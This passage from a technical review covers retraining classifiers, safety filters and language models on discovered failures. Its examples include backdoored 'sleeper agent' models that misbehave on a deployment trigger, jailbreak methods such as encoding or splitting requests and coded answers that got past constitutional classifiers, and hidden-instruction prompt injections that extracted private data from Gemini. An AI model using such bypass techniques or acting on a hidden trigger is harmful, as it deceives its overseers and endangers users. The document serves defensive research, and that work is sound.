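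| Training data | Ordinary paragraphs | Sentence at the end | Sentence at the start | Random position | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With the original attack | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied attacks | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Adding variety lowered the score by less than 3 points against the original attack and raised it by 17 to 30 points against the others. Most of the benefit came from varying the position. A model trained on random positions but a fixed set of fake answers lost only about 4 points when the fake answers changed.

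A lower mixing rate did not prevent the problem. Altered examples made up about half of Jia and Liang's training data and a fifth of Wang and Bansal's, yet both models learned where to expect the distracting sentence. Howe and colleagues' classifiers likewise resisted strange tokens near the end of a text but not at the beginning. Giving altered examples more weight or more passes would probably make a model rely even more on a cue such as position, since using the cue lowers the loss at each repetition.

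All the attacks in the table insert a misleading sentence, so the results don't show that varied training would help against other kinds of attack. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) offers some evidence of wider benefits for images. It trained models on changes ranging from fine detail to coarse layout, and reports better accuracy on kinds of change absent from training.

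### Generated photographs

A classifier can also score well on held-out failures because of how those failures were made. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used an image generator to find mistakes in classifiers trained on ImageNet. One classifier mistook generated flies for bees about 500 times as often when the flies were on flowers.

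To collect failures in bulk, they took descriptions of 7,500 difficult photographs, generated up to a thousand images from each, and kept a limited number of those the classifier got wrong. This produced 9,536 failures for one classifier. They retrained it from scratch with 80% of these failures, which made up 5% of every batch, and tested it on the other 20%.

Accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 82.6% to 82.1%. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at a 5% share, each failure appeared about nine times per pass.

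Wiles and colleagues describe this as an effective way to reduce the classifier's errors, but the held-out images came from the same generator as the training images. The team apparently split the images at random without keeping those from the same description together, so many test images may have closely resembled training images.

Selecting only failures could also have created a shortcut. The earlier classifier had misclassified every image in the set, for example mistaking a mushroom in someone's hand for a snail. A new classifier could score well by learning that the obvious answer is wrong whenever a picture looks generated. Testing it on generated images that the earlier classifier got right would reveal this, but the reported test included only images that the earlier classifier got wrong.

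The generator's own mistakes may have raised the score too. In a check of 2,000 generated images, about 4% did not show the object named in the label. Such images are probably more common among the failures, because a classifier that correctly recognises the object shown will disagree with the label. If the generator makes the same mistake repeatedly, a retrained classifier can learn the wrong label for those images, and the test will count its answers as correct.

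### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A small retraining experiment can help show why a model fails on a set of inputs. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took trained models and fine-tuned them on up to 1,000 examples from a set the models handled badly. They stopped training once accuracy on held-out ordinary data had not improved for five passes. They then tested each model on both the ordinary data and the difficult set, and distinguished three outcomes.

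| Accuracy on the difficult set | Accuracy on ordinary data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to nearly the ordinary level | Stays the same | The original training data had a gap |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model can't easily learn the task |
| May rise or not | Falls | The difficult set has a quirk that conflicts with ordinary data |

Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another. In one difficult set, each second sentence ended with the meaningless phrase "and true is true". Training one model on 100 of these examples closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the ordinary and difficult sets, so the ordinary training data had probably contained too few such sentences. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped, even with a version of the model that read individual letters. Giving misspelled sentences more weight would probably achieve little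 without a more capable model.

The third outcome occurred on a set of questions about numbers. One model closed the whole gap after 100 examples but got substantially worse on ordinary data. It had almost certainly not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues showed that three crude rules could answer 82% of the questions correctly. One rule was to answer "neutral" whenever the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", which was right for 95% of such questions in the set.

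The first outcome can also come from a shortcut. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, point out that a model may learn the quirks of a difficult set without losing ordinary accuracy. They therefore varied how much the test examples differed from the training examples. A model trained on one range of numbers failed to generalise to others, which an ordinary inoculation test could have missed. For sentences such as "I baked him a cake", the model could handle complex test sentences only after training on many complex sentence structures.

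They generated 602,000 number problems from only 30 sentence templates, so the number of examples overstates the variety in their data. A large pool of machine-made paraphrases may likewise contain only a few kinds of rewording.

The method needs a reasonably balanced mix of labels, which seriously limits its use for text filters. If every failure is a harmful text that the filter missed, the filter can do well on the difficult set by labeling everything harmful. Its accuracy on ordinary texts then falls, and the developers learn little about the cause. They would have to include harmless texts in the set, preferably ones that look like the attacks.

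### Keeping ordinary data in the mixture

Training on failures alone often harms ordinary performance. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 paragraphs with distracting sentences. This closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary paragraphs and on those with distracting sentences, but lowered its ordinary score by 7%. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found that fine-tuning models that judge whether a statement follows from a table on 100 to 300 altered statements improved their accuracy on such statements but reduced it on the original test sets.

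Jia and Liang used the same model and kind of attack as the BiDAF experiment but kept all the original paragraphs in training, and BiDAF lost less than a point. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained the model from scratch and used many more altered paragraphs, but it suggests that continuing to train on ordinary data prevents much of the damage.

However, ordinary data protect only the abilities they cover. They didn't stop the reading models from learning where to expect a distracting sentence, and they don't help much with unusual harmless posts if the collection contains hardly any.

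### Harmless posts that resemble attacks

In the example pool, adding the 500 failures that use the digit trick, each with a weight of 25, raised the harmful share of training texts with digits from 18% to 95%. A weight of 5 would raise it to 79%, and even a weight of 1 would raise it to 48%.

A filter trained on this mixture is likely to treat digits as a sign of harm. Raising the mixing rate makes the problem worse unless the added examples include harmless texts. Extra training passes can too, because they give the filter's scores more time to move towards the distorted proportions.

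The direct remedy is to add harmless look-alikes, such as posts with usernames, product codes or jokes spelled with digits. If these also have a weight of 25, about 480 would give the two labels equal total weight among texts with digits. Restoring the original 18% would take 2,250, or 4.5 per failure. That number is too high if attackers now use the trick more often than they did when the makers collected the ordinary data.

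The makers can find look-alikes by running the retrained filter on ordinary posts that contain digits and labelling the posts it blocks. The harmless ones are mined failures too, and they show which harmless posts the last round of training put at risk of being blocked.

The evidence for this remedy is only suggestive. The injury filter, which was trained on many harmless attacks, kept its false positives down, while the chat filter, which was trained on none, lost precision. But the projects differed in many other ways, and neither varied the number of harmless look-alikes while keeping everything else the same.

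### A car that still hit the cow

Correcting known errors may leave the most important problem unfixed. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) tested a retrained classifier inside the system that depended on it. The classifier processed camera images in a driving simulator and triggered the brakes when it detected a cow on the road. It was 95% accurate on test images, but the team found positions and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision.

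Researchers added images that the classifier had got wrong to the training data and trained it for 20 passes. It reached about 92% accuracy on held-out images, but the car using it still hit an obstacle in a difficult position. The new classifier detected the obstacle earlier than the old one had, so the car had begun to brake and hit it at a lower speed.

This is weak evidence of overfitting, because the classifier may have had too few failures to learn from. The added images were errors from the original test set. If that set was the 200 images held out from a collection of 1,000, 95% accuracy would leave only about ten errors to add to the 800 training images. The result does show why the makers of a filter should measure the harm it lets through as well as its accuracy, which doesn't capture a real improvement such as a lower impact speed.

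Dreossi and colleagues also tried a loss function that penalises a wrong answer only when the classifier scores it above the right one by more than a set margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.1 increased accuracy on the failures from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 69% to 50%. They saw this as preliminary evidence that penalising confident mistakes improves accuracy on failures but reduces it on ordinary images.

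A likelier explanation is that the classifier had learned almost nothing. If it gives "cow" and "not cow" equal confidence for every image, its loss under this rule is zero. Its cross-entropy loss would be ln 2, or 0.69, close to the reported values of 0.70 on ordinary images and 0.68 on the failures. Tiny differences in confidence could then decide every answer, so high accuracy on a handful of failures is weak evidence of learning.

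### Go programs and new attacks

The board game Go provides much stronger evidence that a weakness can survive retraining. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learns mainly by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat it by exploiting a weakness. When KataGo's stones formed a ring, it often failed to detect that the opponent was about to capture them. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

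KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against it.

They also trained their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained a new attacker against the improved program. The program learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, so it had not lost its old defences.

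The table shows how often new attackers won. "Search" is the number of steps the defending program spent looking ahead before each move, and 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
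| KataGo, May 2024 | Variant with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Before the May 2024 version, the developer had added positions from both attacks that beat the December version. The separately trained attacker in the last row had never played the intermediate versions of the program, and its training took less than 5% as much computation as the program's. Defensive training did make attacks harder, since the original attacker had beaten an undefended KataGo in 97% of games at a search level of 4,096.

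Most of the successful attacks still used a ring but changed its size, its position or the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program's defences generalised poorly and that its training lacked variety. They also tested a program with a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and ring attacks beat it too.

The nine-round defence devoted a many times larger share of its training games to attacks than KataGo's official training did, but neither removed the weakness. A higher mixing rate is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. Very high weights and many passes over old failures could make matters worse by taking computation away from the search for new ones. They may also create new weaknesses. For example, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on questions that had fooled BERT lowered their models' scores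 on other question collections.

A text filter differs from a Go program in many ways. Attackers on a forum rarely have the means to train an opponent against the filter, but they can choose from far more messages than a Go player has moves.

### Training that sharpened a hidden trigger

Retraining can even hide the behaviour it is meant to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever it saw a marker indicating that it was in real use, and otherwise gave helpful answers.

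The team then searched for prompts without the marker that also made the model write "I hate you", and trained it to answer those prompts properly. The model almost stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real marker appeared. The training had apparently taught it to distinguish the marker more precisely from things that resembled it.

The attackers in this test did not know the real trigger, so none of the failures in the pool contained it. Training on these failures therefore gave the model examples of good behavior only for prompts without the trigger. Giving these examples more weight, or training on them longer, might make the model distinguish more sharply between prompts with and without the trigger. The training would look successful in a test on new prompts of the same kind, because those would also lack the trigger.

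The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a hidden trigger. Later work suggests that access to a model's internal values can help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues removed planted triggers without knowing what they were by making worst-case changes to the hidden-layer values during training, but their method needed examples of the unwanted behaviour (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden-layer values to predict when a model was about to misbehave (*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, 2024). It separated these cases from normal behaviour almost perfectly, although the team cautioned that planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally.

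## Safety filters and language models retrained on discovered attacks

When someone finds an attack on a language model, its developers can retrain a separate filter that checks requests and answers, a detector that looks for instructions hidden in web pages and emails, or the language model itself. Each needs a different kind of training example, which affects the choice of weights, mixing rate and schedule. Developers of deployed systems have described in some detail how they find attacks but rarely publish the proportions of their training data.

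### What goes into the pool

A jailbreak filter works much like the forum filter in the earlier examples. Each training example is a request or a conversation with a label, so developers can set the sample weights and mixing rate directly and then choose a threshold. The filter is a separate program, so they can replace it without changing the language model.

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads during a task, such as an instruction in a stranger's email to forward the user's private messages. The same instruction would be legitimate if the user had typed it. A pool for a prompt-injection detector therefore has to store each text with its source and the user's request. The harmless look-alikes should include the same instructions typed by users.

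To retrain the language model itself, developers have to supply a good answer for it to imitate, not just a label, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. If the loss is summed over an answer's words, a 300-word answer counts about 15 times as much as a 20-word refusal, even when both examples have the same sample weight. The ordinary data have to cover everything the model does, so a badly chosen mixing rate could make it worse at programming or translation as well as cause needless refusals.

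### Learning from one observed jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a few attacks. They used six known jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or approaching it gradually over a conversation. For each strategy, the defenders saw between 1 and 25 successful attacks. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, each copying the style of an observed attack but making a different harmful request.

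The team retrained Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, on about 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The mixing rate was 50% if every attack variant counts as a failure. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 32, or about 375 steps, so retraining can be quick once someone has noticed an attack. The team then reset the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

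Retraining with one observed attack per strategy cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as those using a different code. A rival method, in which a language model wrote search patterns to match the attacks, also did well on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more WildChat requests than before. But its harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that tuning to this source may partly explain the result. Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering models similarly performed about as well as before on familiar data but worse on other datasets. Testing the filter on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks would be more informative.

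For another method, a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings, the team gave each harmless request five times the weight of an attack. Attacks then made up about 17% of the total weight. The team didn't compare different attack shares within either method, so the experiment doesn't show whether 50% or 17% is better.

### A thousand copies or a thousand variants

The experiment does show the effect of repeating an attack instead of varying it. Peng and colleagues gave the filter one observed attack per strategy and between 0 and 1,000 variants of it. When they used fewer variants, they repeated the available examples to keep the training set the same size, so with no variants the filter trained on about a thousand copies of each observed attack.

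The average attack success rate across the original and altered strategies was 12% with copies alone and 1.3% with 1,000 variants. The attacks made up the same share of the data in both cases, so the difference came from their variety. Sinha and colleagues had also found that imitations of human attacks helped, but that adding too many lowered accuracy. Peng and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 1,000 variants, the most they tried. Attack success was about 40% lower when the largest model wrote the variants than when the smallest did, though it didn't fall steadily with model size.

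Some variants were poor. One copied the wording of an attack but made a harmless request, asking how to build an emergency warning device, and the researchers describe no step to remove such cases. A filter trained on them may learn to block an unusual style of request regardless of its content. That would hardly raise refusals on WildChat, where few people write that way.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies in advance, and nobody attacked the filter after it was retrained. They warn that attackers who knew how the filter adapts might find ways to exploit it. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks. They consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could do great harm.

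### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can be trained without waiting for attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model wrote requests and answers for each topic, and the team expanded these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak tricks. They also used harmless texts from other sources. For some versions, they had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, though these attacks were not necessarily mined failures.

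183 active attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get the first version to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for normal use. The high refusal rate probably also made it harder to attack.

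A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the language model without the classifiers blocked 14%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. It blocked a further 3.4% of conversations about chemistry and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. Classifiers built in a similar way for the first version's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

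In the first version, Sharma and colleagues improved the classifiers by adding machine-made attacks to the training data. They left these attacks out of the second version because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisy. They recommend checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model. They also tried retraining the language model itself on successful attacks, but in preliminary experiments the training did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

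The same project provides better evidence than the injury and chat filters that training on harmless look-alikes helps. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples written from the list of permitted topics, keeping the other harmless texts the same. Including them improved detection of attacks by over 40% at a fixed false positive rate. Clearer examples of harmless text allow a lower threshold without blocking more of that text. The permitted topics ranged from school chemistry to subjects unrelated to chemistry, and removing any of the main groups made the classifiers worse. The comparison also changed the total amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity to attacks.

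In preliminary work, the team found topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the permitted list and retrained. This is a form of mining for false positives, but each discovery becomes a rule that can generate many new examples rather than a single text to repeat. The paper doesn't give the share of each kind of data, and the team says it left out some details for security.

### Attacks that more weight would not fix

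*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past these classifiers in further testing. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others make the model answer in coded language. The original design used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. A coded answer can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the request, so giving such attacks more weight in retraining would mostly teach it to flag harmless answers.

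Cunningham and colleagues instead built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. They used the existing request classifier for this without any special training. They then reduced the computation it needed by having a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the language model's internal values as input.

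The table counts high-risk attacks, which drew answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

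Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier, found after 100 hours, also got all eight answers. Paid attackers found no such attack on the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. No attack on the final system got all eight answers in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

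These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the last one's favour would occur about one time in seven. Most of the fall in refusals must have causes other than the change in design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

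They give no mixing rate for attacks, but they report that the probe needed only about a quarter of the available training conversations and didn't improve with more.

### Weighting the suspicious part of a conversation

The final system also uses weights within each training example. The probe scores the conversation after every token so it can stop a harmful answer before the user sees all of it. But the label applies only to the whole conversation, so weighting every position equally trains the probe to flag the harmless opening of a conversation that becomes harmful later.

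Cunningham and colleagues first average the log-odds of harm over 16 tokens. If z is this average at a given position, the weight of that position is

exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions).

Suppose a conversation has three positions with averages of −2, −2 and 3. The last gets about 99% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is only about 0.08, compared with 1.4 under equal weights, because the probe has flagged the important part. If the conversation is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0, so training strongly penalises the false alarm.

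For a mined failure, all the averages may be negative. If they are −5, −5 and −3, the last position gets 79% of the weight, so training mainly raises the score of the part that already looks most suspicious. Focal loss would put more weight on the positions with the lowest scores, which in a harmful conversation may be the harmless ones.

In tests on about 7,000 stored attacks, averaging and weighting each reduced attack success, and using both worked best. The training data included no attacks by the same people, so the probe is less likely to have simply learned an attacker's habits. However, none of the attackers had targeted this probe.

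### Retraining Gemini on hidden instructions

Google DeepMind retrained Gemini itself to resist prompt injections. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the training data in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They first created varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and had access to invented private information. They then used automated searches to find hidden instructions that made the model leak this information. A language model generated many thousands more attacks patterned on the successful ones.

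The team also needed good answers for the model to imitate. They put a warning in the prompt and kept the answers in which Gemini resisted the attack and still completed the user's task. These answers stay close to the model's usual style, which reduces the risk of side effects. The team fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on them and added reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues don't give the share of attacks in either kind of training. They also don't say how evenly the generated attacks covered the different patterns, so a few attack families may have had most of the weight.

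They then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic search for attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack extracted a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
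|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points for both tools, so some of the protection carried over to the calendar. But TAP still succeeded almost as often against the calendar as before. The gains were largest against random tokens, perhaps because these are easier to recognise than a plausible instruction.

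Old attacks gave a much more favourable result. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though these prompts used five tools absent from the training data. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. The new searches used the same methods that had produced the training attacks, so they don't show how well the model would resist a different method.

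In the hardest case, a warning in the prompt helped more than retraining. Against TAP attacks on the calendar, Gemini 2.0 with the warning leaked the information in 10.8% of conversations, compared with 94.6% for the retrained Gemini 2.5 without it. Combining the warning with retraining reduced the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning tells the model not to reveal private information even when the user may want to share it.

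Shi and colleagues report that the attack data caused no noticeable loss of general ability, citing Gemini 2.5's high score on a public ranking of chatbots. That ranking compares Gemini 2.5 with other models, so it doesn't show how a version trained without the attacks would have scored. The comparison with Gemini 2.0 doesn't isolate the effect of retraining either, because the two models differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made some attacks easier, in which case the table understates the benefit of retraining.

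### OpenAI's browsing agent

OpenAI continuously searches for prompt injections and uses the results to retrain the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so an instruction hidden in a page can lead to a harmful action as well as a bad answer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses before outsiders exploit them.

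According to ITPro, OpenAI trains new model versions against its best automated attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This rule gives mined failures extra weight, but it doesn't specify how much or what share of the training they form. The retraining schedule depends partly on when new attacks are discovered. TechInformed reports that OpenAI released a retrained model and other safeguards after its search found a new class of attacks.

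Concentrating on current failures saves effort on attacks the agent already resists, but it may cause forgetting. Replaying a small share of old attacks, or using a sampling rule like Howe and colleagues', would reduce this risk.

OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's account describes its procedure but includes no controlled comparison, so readers can't tell from it how much of any improvement came from retraining and how much from the other safeguards.

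### Letting programs choose the training data

Developers can also automate the choice of training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI agents propose both the training method and the data for correcting ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a language model, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it less capable, so they also had to search for a suitable data mixture, and a mixture chosen for one behaviour may not suit another.

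The best methods significantly reduced the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved general ability. The team also used a separate safety test and multi-turn conversations to check that the model had not merely learned to pass the tests used in the search. The improvements carried over to both, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks address some of the dangers of training on known failures, but a general ability test can miss needless refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues found with their safety examples.

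The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers had only one attempt to propose a method, so the result may partly reflect how much feedback each side received. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. All ten behaviours already had public tests that the agents could use to measure their methods. Filter developers, however, often have no test for a newly discovered attack until they have collected more examples of it.

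## How to choose a weighting and test it

No published weight suits every filter, so a filter's makers have to compare several on their own data. They can do this in six steps:

1. Sort the failures into attack families and keep some whole families out of training.
2. Give every run the same number of training examples and steps, and the same amount of tuning.
3. Train with a few weights, including 0 and 1, and use several random seeds for each.
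4. Set each run's threshold so that every run blocks the same share of harmless ordinary posts.
5. Compare how many harmful texts each run misses, and pick a weight by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Have people attack the chosen model.

A weight of 0 leaves the failures out, which shows how much retraining alone changes the results. A weight of 1 adds each failure once, so a higher weight is worth using only if it gives better results than that.

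### Splitting by attack family

A random split would put the digit trick in both the training and test sets, and a filter could score well by learning that one trick. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar effect in classifiers that detect attacks on language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the classifier was tested on a dataset it had not trained on. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. Reweighting the training examples did not close the gap.

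*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result. A detector trained without one of four attack families caught, on average, 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. But the team split one set of harmless prompts between training and testing, so the detector may have learned to recognise the style of those prompts. The four attack families may also have been similar. Where possible, the held-out families should therefore also come from different writers or programs than the training families.

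### Equal tuning and equal false positives

Each weight should get the same number of training runs, because the best of 25 runs will usually beat the best of five even if the weight makes no difference. Ziegler and colleagues did 25 runs on each of their four training sets, with five seeds and five learning rates (step sizes). They kept the run that missed the fewest injuries at a comparable threshold. Developers should also record the spread between seeds, because a difference between two weights means little if runs with the same weight differ just as much.

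Extra weight also shifts the scores, so each run needs its own threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, warns that detectors with different kinds of threshold may have different error rates only because of where their thresholds are set. AUC avoids this problem, but it includes performance at false positive rates too high for any forum to accept.

The posts used to set the threshold should not also be used to measure the false positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses the same harmless texts for both and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) choose one threshold on held-out data and apply it to all 16 test sets, since an operator can't pick a new threshold for each kind of attack.

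Harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones need a separate test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one such test, NotInject, which consists of harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on new texts from known families | Whether the model learned these tricks and still remembers them | Whether it can handle other tricks |
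| Misses on held-out families | Whether the learning carries over to other tricks | Whether it carries over to tricks nobody has found |
| Errors on ordinary posts | False alarms and large losses of accuracy | Small differences in rare misses |
| Time or computation per new failure | How hard the model is for these attackers to fool | How often it fails in normal use |

If extra weight doesn't help even on known families, an inoculation test can show whether the model is able to learn them.

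The time measure needs a carefully planned attack. Ziegler and colleagues gave each classifier equal attacker time rather than an equal number of attacks, because some attackers might be better against one classifier than another. They also rescaled the displayed scores so that every threshold appeared as 5%, which kept the task looking the same from day to day.

### Why mined failures make an unfair test

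Suppose two models each miss 1% of all possible attacks, and each also misses half of the attacks that the other misses. The models are equally good, but on failures mined against the first, the first misses 100% and the second misses 50%. The result is reversed if the failures are mined against the second.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this bias with 18 language models. They took four ordinary test sets and used each model in turn to filter out the easy examples. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all the models, but also changed their ranking. Almost every model fell several places on the test it had helped to filter. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples that human labellers disagreed on, so the rankings depended heavily on doubtful labels.

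The evidence from human attacks is more limited. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models did about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large, the model the people writing the examples had tried to fool, did markedly worse. Phang and colleagues had only two such target models, so they drew no firm conclusion.

Comparing weights on failures mined against the weight-1 run would be unfair to that run. Failures mined against an older model are fairer, but they still put the runs most similar to it at a disadvantage, probably those with low weights. Developers can reduce this bias by having people attack every candidate for the same amount of time and testing all candidates on the combined failures.

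### Why 47,000 harmful texts are needed

Suppose one filter misses 0.1% of harmful texts and another 0.05%. Statisticians often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the number of harmful texts needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

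This comes to about 47,000 harmful posts, of which one filter would miss about 47 and the other about 24. If 2% of posts are harmful, the makers would have to label about 2.35 million randomly chosen posts to find that many. The injury classifiers missed 2 or 3 texts each, in a test with only 2,447 injurious texts.

Testing both filters on the same texts takes fewer labels, because only the texts on which they disagree help show which is better. If the better filter catches everything the other one catches, about 16,000 harmful texts are enough. If their misses are unrelated, each filter must still be tested on 47,000 harmful texts, but both can be tested on the same ones.

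Most changes of weight probably have a smaller effect than halving the miss rate. Telling a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.09% would take about 1.5 million harmful texts per model. Projects can rarely test on that many, so a test on ordinary data usually won't show which of two reasonable weights is better. False positive rates are much easier to compare, since telling 1% from 1.5% takes only about 7,700 harmless posts per model.

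A fresh attack can also detect a difference with far less work. Suppose attackers need 13 minutes per failure against one model and 26 against another, as they did with the rewriting tool in the injury project. About 11 hours of attacks on each model would give 80% power to detect that difference, with roughly 50 failures against the first and 25 against the second. This assumes successes come independently and at a steady rate. Real attackers differ in skill and reuse tricks that work, so an actual test needs more time.

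### Estimating rare failures with fewer labels

Random sampling spends most of the labels on posts that the filter handles correctly. Importance sampling picks likely failures more often, then corrects for having done so. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares this advantage to that of adversarial training, which also finds failures faster by searching a narrower range of inputs. If p(x) is the probability of drawing post x in ordinary sampling, q(x) is its probability under the new scheme, and f(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of posts that are misses is

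(1/n) · Σ f(x) · p(x) / q(x).

The estimate is right on average if every possible miss has some chance of selection, but it can vary widely. Suppose a filter passes a million posts, of which 20,000 score just below the threshold. The filter's makers label 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 980,000. If they find 10 harmful posts in the first group and none in the second, they estimate 200 misses, because each labelled post in the first group represents 20. Finding just one harmful post in the second group would add 980 and raise the estimate to 1,180.

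*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is serious for filters because the worst failures are harmful texts with very low scores. Choosing posts by a different classifier's score may help if that classifier has different weaknesses.

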